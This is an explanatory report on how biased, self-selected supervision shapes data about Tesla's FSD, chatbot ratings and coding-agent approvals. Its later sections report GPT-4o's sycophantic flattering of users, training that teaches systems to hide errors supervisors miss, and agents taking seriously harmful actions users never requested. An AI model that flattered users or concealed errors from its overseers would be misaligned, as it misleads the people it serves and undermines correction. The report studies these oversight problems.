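Tesla also uses the dashboard to argue that FSD drivers are rarely distracted. It counted 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between October 6 and December 5, 2025. In 2.5 percent of them, the car had given the driver some kind of attention warning in the previous seven seconds, and in 0.6 percent it had asked the driver to look at the road. Even so, these percentages amount to about 13 million and 3 million lane changes.

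The main weakness is that Tesla counted warnings, and a driver can be inattentive without receiving one. Monitoring systems wait before issuing a warning, and they can classify a distracted driver as attentive, as Ford's did in San Antonio. That driver's last alert came eight seconds before the impact, so a seven-second window might have missed it. Tesla's system is different, but the dashboard does not measure how often the system misses a distracted customer.

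Tesla took a more direct measure by analyzing where drivers looked during 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Drivers made at least one relevant check in about 92 percent of lane changes with FSD on, compared with 91 percent of changes to the left and 81 percent of changes to the right when driving by hand. But these were Tesla's engineering vehicles rather than customers' cars, and a look at the car's screen counted as a relevant check. Tesla says results it submitted separately show that drivers without safety training behaved similarly on demonstration rides.

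Drivers on highways showed signs of fatigue one-third as often per mile with FSD on as when driving manually. Google's volunteers also reported that their automated commute was less tiring. Less fatigue does not necessarily mean better supervision, because a rested driver may still be looking away from the road.

Tesla's most striking crash figures, in the same part of the dashboard, are 99 percent fewer minor crashes per lane change on highways and 95 percent fewer on other roads. The comparison group is better here because it includes only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. But a system can lower its crash rate per lane change by making many easy lane changes that a person would not bother with. The smaller reductions per mile are a better guide to the overall risk of a trip.

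### The errors in Tesla's public claims

Tesla's advertising has relied on a much cruder comparison with the average American driver. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said a car using FSD was ten times safer. Carrier Management reported in May 2026 that Reuters had asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind such claims, and that ten called the result misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation.

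The largest error was that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, it counted crashes that set off an airbag, but for other cars it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot traveled about three times as far between crashes as the average car, instead of ten times. Two other researchers checked the calculation.

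Benedetti cautioned that this did not make FSD three times safer, partly because Teslas are newer. They are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have features that help prevent crashes. According to Tesla's dashboard, early Teslas without active safety features had two to three times as many major crashes per mile as newer ones on the same type of road, though people were driving both by hand. A difference as large as the one Benedetti found could therefore arise without automation.

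In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation because Autopilot's many highway miles had improved the result. It kept the airbag mismatch and now claimed that FSD was seven times safer. It also estimated that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year. The estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles, and each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

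The researchers also objected to the five-second rule because federal reporting uses 30 seconds. A longer window includes crashes in which the automation creates a danger and the driver takes over but can't escape it, as well as crashes like the one in Katy, where the driver had overridden FSD. A careful analysis would report results for both windows.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. The dashboard avoids the two worst errors because it uses the same definition of a crash for both groups and compares Teslas with other Teslas. The other objections still apply, especially that drivers choose when to turn FSD on and that the results measure the driver and the software together.

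*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also gave its public figures to regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden. According to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and conducts its own tests. RDW declined to say whether it had assessed if Tesla's American figures were valid. Tesla states in the dashboard that it spent several months auditing that data set with RDW. An audit could confirm the number of crashes and miles without showing whether the groups are comparable.

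Waymo's crash rate is easier to interpret because its robotaxis have no driver supervising them, so the rate mainly reflects the automation. The company compares it with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, matching crashes by severity and adjusting for the roads its cars use. It also works with outside researchers and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals.

### Insurers found no reduction in older cars

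IIHS, which has no stake in selling FSD, studied older BMW and Nissan models and found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation (Level 2) lowered crash rates. Emergency braking and similar features had already shown benefits, so researchers who compare an automated car with a basic one can easily attribute those benefits to the automation.

This finding does not refute Tesla's figures. The older systems mainly kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance, while FSD also handles intersections and turns. Insurers also usually know whether a car has a system but not whether it was on during a crash, so their data can hide a benefit if owners seldom use it. The finding does show that Level 2 automation does not automatically reduce crashes, and that any claim about FSD needs evidence from that system.

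### What the federal reports count

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The manufacturer must report within five days of learning of the crash, even if it has not verified the information.

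By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85 percent of all those on Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them, so Tesla's share of reports does not show that its systems cause 85 percent of such crashes. Other companies may depend on owners to tell them, as Ford did after the San Antonio crash, and may never learn of some crashes.

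The number of reports also depends on how many cars a company has on the road and how much people use the automation. NHTSA does not require companies to report either figure, so nobody can turn the reports into crash rates. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a tool for comparing companies. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near-misses, because of the extra work for industry.

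The same problem affects changes over time. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported 236 crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total and up from 135 in March. The increase could reflect more danger, more use or both, since FSD subscriptions grew by two-thirds in the year to September and people may drive more in summer.

Even Tesla's reports may be late or incomplete. NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). A crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, as two senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Missing such crashes would make FSD look safer relative to the national average, which does not depend on Tesla's transmissions. It would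 distort a comparison between groups of Teslas only if Tesla missed a larger share of crashes in one group.

### Two Teslas stopped on the freeway

The public version of a crash report can omit the most important facts. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the maker designed the system for, and the written account of the crash. According to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly does this. NHTSA still receives the information, but outside researchers do not.

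Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the consequences. On October 6, at about 9:25 p.m., a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, when one truck knocked it into another. The 43-year-old driver died. On October 31, shortly after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 was stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a Ford pickup hit it from behind and killed its driver.

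Tesla's reports described the automation in both cars as "verified engaged" and gave their speed as 0 mph, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. All three confidential items were blacked out. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, or why they had stopped.

The system may have stopped the car because the driver had ignored its warnings. FSD does this as a safety measure, but stopping on a freeway leaves the car exposed to traffic, as the Honda was in San Antonio. The driver might have been asleep, ill or distracted. The system might instead have braked for something that was not there, or the driver might have stopped the car. The public reports give no basis for choosing among these explanations, which would place the failure with the supervisor, the automation or the way the car responds when supervision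 fails.

Neither crash can be in the dashboard's FSD figures, although both happened within the period it covers. The dashboard counts FSD crashes only in cars with Hardware 4, and Tesla built 2020 models with an earlier computer. The figures therefore exclude the many owners who use FSD in older cars.

Journalists have tried to fill some of the gaps by matching the remaining details to police and news reports. For July 2026, Lambert found four fatal crashes, with seven deaths in total, that the public had not known involved the automation. In one, a Tesla turning left in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Autopilot does not make turns at intersections, so either FSD was turning or the driver had taken over shortly before. The blacked-out account would probably show which. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and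 Parkinson, 2026) described further cases in November.

Researchers can use matching to identify crashes that deserve investigation, but not to calculate a crash rate for FSD. Without the software version, they can't separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes in the federal reports or check the dashboard's crash counts against those reports.

### Data that would settle the matter

At a minimum, researchers would need the number of crashes and miles driven for each system, software version and computer, broken down by road type, weather and time of day. They would also need to know how severe each crash was and when the system was on in the seconds before it. The senators asked NHTSA to require much of this, including the data behind any public safety claim. Tesla already collects enough data to supply most of it, and could give independent researchers access without publishing individual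 trips.

Even with complete records, crash comparisons could be biased because owners choose when to use FSD. Tesla could largely solve this problem by offering free trials to a random selection of owners. Researchers would then compare all crashes, including those in manual driving, between owners who were offered the trial and those who were not, so it would not matter when each owner turned the system on. If FSD halved the crash rate on 40 percent of an owner's miles, that owner's overall rate would fall by 20 percent. At about 0.5 major crashes per million miles and 1,000 miles of driving a month, reliably detecting such a reduction would take roughly 120,000 cars in each group for six months. Tesla's fleet is large enough, and the company has offered free trials before.

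Such an experiment would show whether giving ordinary owners FSD makes their driving safer overall. To learn how the car would drive without their supervision, researchers would need recordings of interventions. Tesla tracks the miles between interventions, and former employees told Reuters that screens in its Utah office showed the figure. But owners also intervene for reasons unrelated to danger, so researchers would have to simulate what would have happened without each intervention and estimate how other road users would have reacted. They would also need a random sample of trips without interventions, to find errors that drivers missed but that caused no harm.

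## How the customer population shapes the training data

Tesla trains new versions of FSD on recordings from customers' cars, so what the system learns depends on who the customers are and how they use it. Customers are not a random sample of drivers, and they don't use FSD on a random sample of trips. This causes selection bias, the error that arises when the people or situations in the data differ systematically from those the conclusion is about.

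A traffic situation has to pass several filters before it reaches the training set. A Tesla owner has to encounter it, and FSD has to be on if engineers want to learn how the system handles it. The driver corrects the car or lets it continue. The car has to upload the recording, and engineers or their software has to select it. The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose a situation is half as common on owners' trips as on other people's, owners are half as likely as usual to have FSD on when it occurs, and cars are half as likely as usual to upload it. Compared with other situations, it will then be one-eighth as common in the data as on the road.

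### Who buys the system and who gets in

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of FSD users. The 103 Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed during the beta were 42 years old on average, and 52 percent had a bachelor's or master's degree. One in five lived in California, which has about 12 percent of the US population, and 8 percent lived in Colorado, which has about 2 percent. The interviewees came from online forums, so some of the imbalance may reflect who uses forums rather than who buys the car.

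Where owners live probably matters more for training than their age or education, because the cameras record the roads near their homes. A fleet concentrated in California would supply few recordings of lane markings under snow. Owners' driving habits matter mainly when the network learns by imitating how they drive.

For about a year, Tesla also selected beta users by their Safety Score. According to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, Tesla said that most drivers scored 80. The reported threshold for the beta was 98, so the people supervising it drove much more smoothly than a typical owner. This helps with imitation, since developers want the network to copy good drivers. It does less to improve the supervisors' corrections, because the score hardly measured how well they supervised.

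### Where customers switch it on

Tesla's safety dashboard for European regulators shows how customers' choices change the data. In the first quarter of 2024, 73 percent of FSD miles in North America were on highways and 2 percent were on local streets. By the last quarter of 2025, the highway share had fallen to 62 percent and the local share had risen to almost 5 percent. Tesla attributes the shift to version 13, released at the end of 2024.

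Drivers' choices about where to use the system may create a feedback loop. They use it where it works well, so Tesla collects the most evidence of the system's performance there. When a new version handles city streets better, customers use it on more of them, and Tesla starts to receive recordings of the system's remaining errors there.

In 2025, Tesla owners in North America manually drove 2.8 billion miles on local streets, 34 times as many as the dashboard shows for FSD. Tesla therefore has many examples of manual driving that it can train FSD to imitate, but much less evidence of the mistakes FSD makes on those streets.

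Road type is only part of the difference. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees took over in bad weather, and also on unfamiliar roads because they did not trust the car there. Nebot and Berrio Perez also warn that early releases can be biased toward easier roads, better weather and more attentive users.

### A low error rate from easy roads

A simple example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. Suppose a system makes 1 error per 10,000 miles in suburbs and 6 in dense cities. Its customers drive 5 percent of their miles in dense cities, while in another population the share is 30 percent. The average error rates are:

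customers: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 errors per 10,000 miles

other population: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.5 errors per 10,000 miles

The same software makes twice as many errors per mile in the second population. A company that looked only at its customers' average error rate would not see this, no matter how many miles the customers drove.

The mix can also mislead engineers about what to fix. Halving the suburban error rate would lower the customers' average by 0.475, while halving the city rate would lower it by only 0.15, so suburban errors look like the better target. In the other population, halving the city rate would help more, lowering the average by 0.9 compared with 0.35 for the suburban rate. A network trained to minimize its average error over the customers' recordings is biased toward suburban driving in the same way.

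### Reweighting and its limits

The usual correction is to give each recording a weight:

weight = share of the situation in the target population ÷ share in the data

In the example, each dense-city mile gets a weight of 30 ÷ 5 = 6, and each suburban mile gets 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. The weighted average of the customers' data is then 2.5, the correct figure for the other population. Engineers can get much the same effect by using city recordings more often in training.

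Giving a small sample more weight also amplifies its random noise. If customers drive 100,000 miles, about 5,000 of them are in dense cities, where the system makes about three errors. With so few errors, the true city rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 17.5 errors per 10,000 miles, which puts the reweighted average anywhere from about 1.1 to 6. A thousand times as many miles would solve this problem by making the city rate accurate to within about 4 percent.

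Reweighting can't help with a situation that never appears in the data, because the formula would require dividing by its share, which is zero. If no customer has used FSD at a certain kind of tram junction, engineers have no recording of how FSD behaves there to give more weight to. They can simulate the junction, send a test car, or hope that what the network learned elsewhere carries over, which it sometimes does. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Tesla adapted version 13 to driving on the left in Australia and New Zealand. But they also report that the system is inconsistent at choosing its lane before turns, particularly where traffic drives on the left, and can misread speed limits that apply only at certain times. They don't establish whether a lack of local recordings causes these weaknesses.

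The categories used to reweight the data can also be too broad. If customers drive in the city mainly on Sunday mornings, counting those miles six times still leaves Friday evenings underrepresented. Engineers can adjust only for differences they have recorded, and Tesla's dashboard lacks several obvious ones, such as weather and time of day.

### Interventions as labels

When a driver corrects the car, the recording shows engineers what the car was doing and what the driver did instead. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,162 such takeovers from production cars driven by ordinary drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars stored the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. They used a different system from Tesla's, with laser sensors as well as cameras.

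Navigation was the most common problem in the logs, at 35.8 percent, followed by lane changes at 33.5 percent and avoiding obstacles at 22.3 percent. A company that used every takeover as a safety label would therefore be labeling some navigation errors, such as missed turns, as safety problems.

Copying the driver's correction is also risky. The network learns to react late if the driver did, and to avoid a reasonable maneuver if the driver overrode one out of nervousness.

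Ren and colleagues tried to repair the labels before training on them. They created alternatives by moving the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the car's own plans. A second network, trained on the takeovers and on driving that needed no correction, scored the alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than what had happened in the six seconds before the takeover, it became the new example to imitate.

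In scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the original system succeeded 70.9 percent of the time. Training directly on the drivers' corrections raised this to 75.3 percent, and training on the repaired examples raised it to 81.6 percent. Imperfect supervisors therefore supply useful data, but more than half of the improvement came from the repairs.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The repair works only on mistakes that led to a takeover. Ren and colleagues treat the automated driving outside those six seconds as good driving and leave it unchanged. If the car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking at a phone, and nothing happens, the recording still counts as good driving.

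Some researchers state the underlying assumption openly. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots, argue that when a person chooses not to intervene, this "means the robot's actions were already good enough." They model the choice as

probability of intervening = Φ(H − E − c)

H is the value of what the person would do, E is the value of what the person expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

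In the formula, complacency also corrupts the labels, because E depends on what the person expects the robot to do, not on what it is about to do. Suppose the person's action is 3 units better than the robot's and intervening takes 1 unit of effort. Someone who foresees the mistake intervenes with probability Φ(2), or 98 percent. Someone who expects the robot to do just as well intervenes with probability Φ(−1), or 16 percent. The robot makes the same error in both cases, but in the second the error is usually recorded as acceptable.

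Korkmaz and Bıyık's method estimates the person's expectations along with the robot's policy, so it could in principle learn to give less weight to a lack of intervention from a trusting supervisor. But it assumes that the supervisor is an imperfect expert who is deciding whether to intervene, and a driver who is asleep or reading is not making that decision.

The earlier model of missed errors shows how the labels can get worse as the car gets better. In that example, the system's dangerous errors fell from 10 to 1 per 1,000 miles, while the share its driver missed rose from 1 to 20 percent. Suppose also that no missed error causes a crash, and that drivers take over another 5 times per 1,000 miles for reasons unrelated to danger.

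| Per million miles (illustrative) | Early version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the driver corrects | 9,900 | 800 |
| Errors that pass as good driving | 100 | 200 |
| Takeovers for other reasons | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of takeovers that mark a dangerous error | 66% | 14% |

With the improved version, most takeovers no longer mark a dangerous error, and one error in five leaves no mark at all.

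Training can make this worse if it rewards the system for avoiding interventions. *RLIF* (2023) describes a method that trains a robot to avoid actions that lead to interventions by giving those actions a negative reward. The method does not require the person's corrections to be optimal, but it needs assumptions about when people intervene. If a driver reliably catches sudden swerves but often misses slightly late braking, a system trained this way learns to stop swerving but gets little training signal to brake earlier, so it keeps the errors its supervisors don't notice. This is a prediction from how the method works, and none of these researchers tested it on customers' cars.

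Fewer interventions do not necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out. The survey also recommends counting a task as assisted if a person helped at any stage, even if the robot finished it alone.

Companies can find some errors that drivers do not correct. Hard braking and crashes leave traces that do not depend on the driver's judgment. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers also look for cases where the network is uncertain or behaves differently from a skilled driver. These methods are likely to catch unusual driving, but less likely to catch a habit that the network shares with the people it learned from, such as rolling slowly through stop signs.

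### What cars upload and engineers select

Cars record far more data than they can send. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, uses a recorder that, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, uploads only "important, interesting events." This saves bandwidth and labeling effort, but someone has to define in advance what counts as interesting, and the recorder may never upload an error that fits none of the definitions.

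Engineers then choose which recordings to prioritize. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had prioritized data from Elon Musk's cars and from "VIP" drivers, including people who made popular videos about FSD. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) summarizes the report, which drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. Several annotators, who reviewed and labeled clips, said they had worked specifically on routes around the offices of Musk's companies and a mansion he had previously owned, and one former employee said the work on Musk's car "felt dishonest."

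Some employees reasonably defended the practice on the grounds that video makers push the system to its limits and so produce useful data. Musk was also testing the car and giving feedback. Neither reason requires extra work on the streets where these people will later judge or film the car. Improvements there make FSD look better to viewers than it is for most customers. New owners may also learn from these videos how much to trust the car, which can affect how they supervise it.

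Fred Lambert, who wrote the Electrek article and had used the beta for more than two years, had long found that FSD did worse in Quebec and the northeastern United States than in videos from California. He suspected that Tesla trained mostly on West Coast roads. The favored routes could also explain the difference, as could enthusiasts' tendency to post their best drives. The employees who described the practice of favoring routes did not measure its effect.

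A training set should be selected unevenly, with a higher share of near-collisions than ordinary traffic has, because a network learns little from another quiet mile of highway. But a test set has to resemble most people's driving to show how the system will perform for them, so a company that tests on the routes it favors will overestimate its progress.

### How chatbot ratings become a training signal

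Chatbot users also supply training data, although they rarely think of themselves as supervisors. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers. In 2025, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what happened when it trained on those ratings.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights determine how the model behaves.

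An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In a made-up example, a user asks about a bad business plan. The original rewards give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user's rating would give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58, but at 50 percent the flattering answer does, at 0.70 to 0.60. The two answers tie at 37.5 percent, so a modest change in the share given to ratings can abruptly change the model's behavior.

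OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

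Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company followed the users' reaction rather than the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call."

The case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early assessment was that the ratings and these other changes may have combined to cause the problem. It still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

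A perfectly representative group of users might have liked the flattering model too, because a rating records whether an answer pleased someone, not whether it was good for them. Selection bias alone is therefore also a poor explanation, and reweighting would not fix the problem. The problem is closer to the complacent driver's, because in both cases the person fails to flag an error and the company trains the model as if the error were a success.

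OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and decided that bad behavior can block a release even when user metrics look good. It also proposed an early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. This could produce more detailed comments, but these volunteers are even less typical of users than the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Users give feedback through what they type next as well as through ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied these typed reactions in two public collections of conversations and concluded that they are a noisy training signal. Negative feedback was common later in conversations, while positive feedback was rare. Prompts that led to positive feedback also scored slightly higher for toxicity than random prompts, possibly because people thank a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. If so, rewarding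 the responses users praise would train the model to comply with such requests.

### Which users rate and share their conversations

People who rate answers are a self-selected group, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions about its data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They may be more likely to rate an answer when it is notably good or bad. Users rated 42,857 of its samples in October 2024, and 75.7 percent of the ratings were positive.

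At another company, ratings gave the opposite impression. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product whose ratings suggested that only 34 percent of answers were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate put the figure at 83 percent. The correction came from an earlier publication of the method they were promoting, so it is not an independent measurement. But it is easy to see how such a gap could arise. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down:

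- If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, 33 percent were satisfied.
- If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate, 83 percent were satisfied.

The 30 clicks fit both explanations equally well. Only outside information about who tends to respond can distinguish them.

Morandi and Viswanathan confirmed this in a simulation, generating biased user ratings for a public set of answers that GPT-4 had already graded. A simple average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that adjusted for topic but used only vague assumptions about response rates still missed it by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough information about how often people click each button reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Real users may behave less predictably than simulated ones.

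Public collections of conversations have a similar problem. WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in return for permission to share their conversations, and many researchers use it to study or train chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, including those of almost 12,000 randomly sampled users, stratified by how often they used it. At the start of the study periods, simple factual questions made up 62 percent of Copilot tasks but only 32 percent of WildChat tasks, while writing text made up 6 percent of Copilot tasks and 23 percent of WildChat tasks. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

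Copilot is also a skewed standard, because people who reach a chatbot through a search engine are likely to ask it for facts. The study found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, while the change in the whole population was about three times as large because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. If FSD customers are similar, data from the enthusiasts of 2021 would be a poor guide to how today's subscribers behave, even if the enthusiasts had not changed.

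Users also filter the data when they choose which conversations to publish. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared links, notes that users probably share what they consider appropriate or valuable. More than 70 percent of its conversations come from ChatGPT and less than 1 percent from Claude.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether reweighting by known categories could remove differences between collections of user conversations. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. They then compared collections two at a time, selecting conversations to match the mix of topics, tasks, types of follow-up and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed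 between 75 and 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so these categories did not explain most of the difference.

These differences also affect later products. Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users in each collection, as developers do to test a chatbot on simulated customers. The models kept the traits of the users they imitated, and the same chatbot's measured quality varied substantially depending on which model tested it. Some of the differences the classifier found may be harmless matters of style, but at least some affect how a chatbot scores in testing.

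### When volume outweighs bias

The best argument for learning from customers is that they encounter events no test crew would ever meet. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, described the fleet's output as a "Niagara Falls of data" equivalent to 500 years of driving every day, from which software selects the most valuable samples. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD by late April 2026. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 110 years of driving a day, so most of Elluswamy's 500 years probably comes from people driving by hand.

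Even so, the customer fleet collects far more examples of rare events than a test crew would. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, the fleet would encounter it about three times a day with FSD on. A crew of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would encounter it about once every 500 days. The crew would collect more examples only if the filters let fewer than about 1 in 1,450 of the fleet's encounters into the training set.

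For training, data volume outweighs bias when three conditions hold: customers encounter the event at least occasionally, something other than chance triggers an upload, and engineers can tell what the car should have done. A child running into the road probably meets all three, because the driver or the car brakes hard and the right response is obvious. An error that supervisors routinely fail to notice may be common in the fleet but still fail the second condition. More miles will then add more examples in which the error looks like good driving.

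More miles help much less with measuring safety. In the example of suburbs and dense cities, the customers' unadjusted average stays at 1.25 errors per 10,000 miles whether they drive a million miles or 10 billion, because extra miles make the average more precise without correcting its bias. The crew of 100 cars could drive 200,000 miles in ten days. If it drove 30 percent of those miles in dense cities, it would expect about 50 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.9 and 3.3 per 10,000 miles. That estimate is better for the other population than the whole fleet's raw average. But the crew would learn almost nothing about events that happen once in 10 million miles, so a developer needs both kinds of data.

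This is also why a total number of miles is a poor target. In January 2026, Musk named 10 billion FSD miles as the amount of data needed for safe driving without supervision. Tesla passed that figure later in the year but still requires customers to supervise. In February, just over 3 billion of the almost 8.3 billion miles driven by then were on city streets, according to The Driven's *Tesla cars with FSD Supervised have officially driven 13 billion kilometres* (2026). Many of the rest were highway miles, and many of both kinds must have come from repeated commutes. More recordings of the same easy commute add little to what the network learned from the first few.

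## Paying users as supervisors of software agents and home robots

Software agents use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as writing and running code or filling in web forms. Like Tesla, their makers rely on paying customers to catch mistakes. But an agent often stops and waits for the user's answer, while a driver using FSD has to work out when to intervene.

Software agents usually get the user's approval through a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to go beyond it. Users can approve a single action or, according to OpenAI, all actions of that type for the session.

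Agents that operate a web browser may also require the user to watch. OpenAI released one, Operator, in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. It returned control to the user for logins and required close supervision on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI called it a research preview, a label AI companies put on experimental products to warn customers to expect errors, as Tesla does with "Beta."

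### What the approval logs show

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, and notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

A high approval rate is not enough to show carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all requests. People also have more to disagree with in a plan than in a routine command. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had given standing permission for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

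Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from checking each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

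This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. The logs, like records of driver takeovers, also omit the errors that nobody noticed.

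### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure missed errors, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

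A separate AI model that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose by approving. Low stakes don't readily explain why they did worse later in the session, a decline that resembles Mackworth's vigilance decrement. But testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared, which would exaggerate the decline.

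Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, the overall rate of such harm would be 0.063 percent with manual approval and 0.072 percent with the automated check, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose which mode to use, as FSD owners choose when to turn FSD on.

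### From user approval to automated checks

Developers have largely concluded that frequent approval prompts make poor safeguards. OpenAI began offering an automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. The company's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that frustrated users were removing all restrictions, writing overly broad permissions or approving commands they did not understand. It illustrates the change with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and rejected 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of the rejected cases, so only 3 led to a question for the user.

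The coding company Cursor has made a similar reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 percent of conversations using the reviewer include an interruption. Anthropic made its automated check the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

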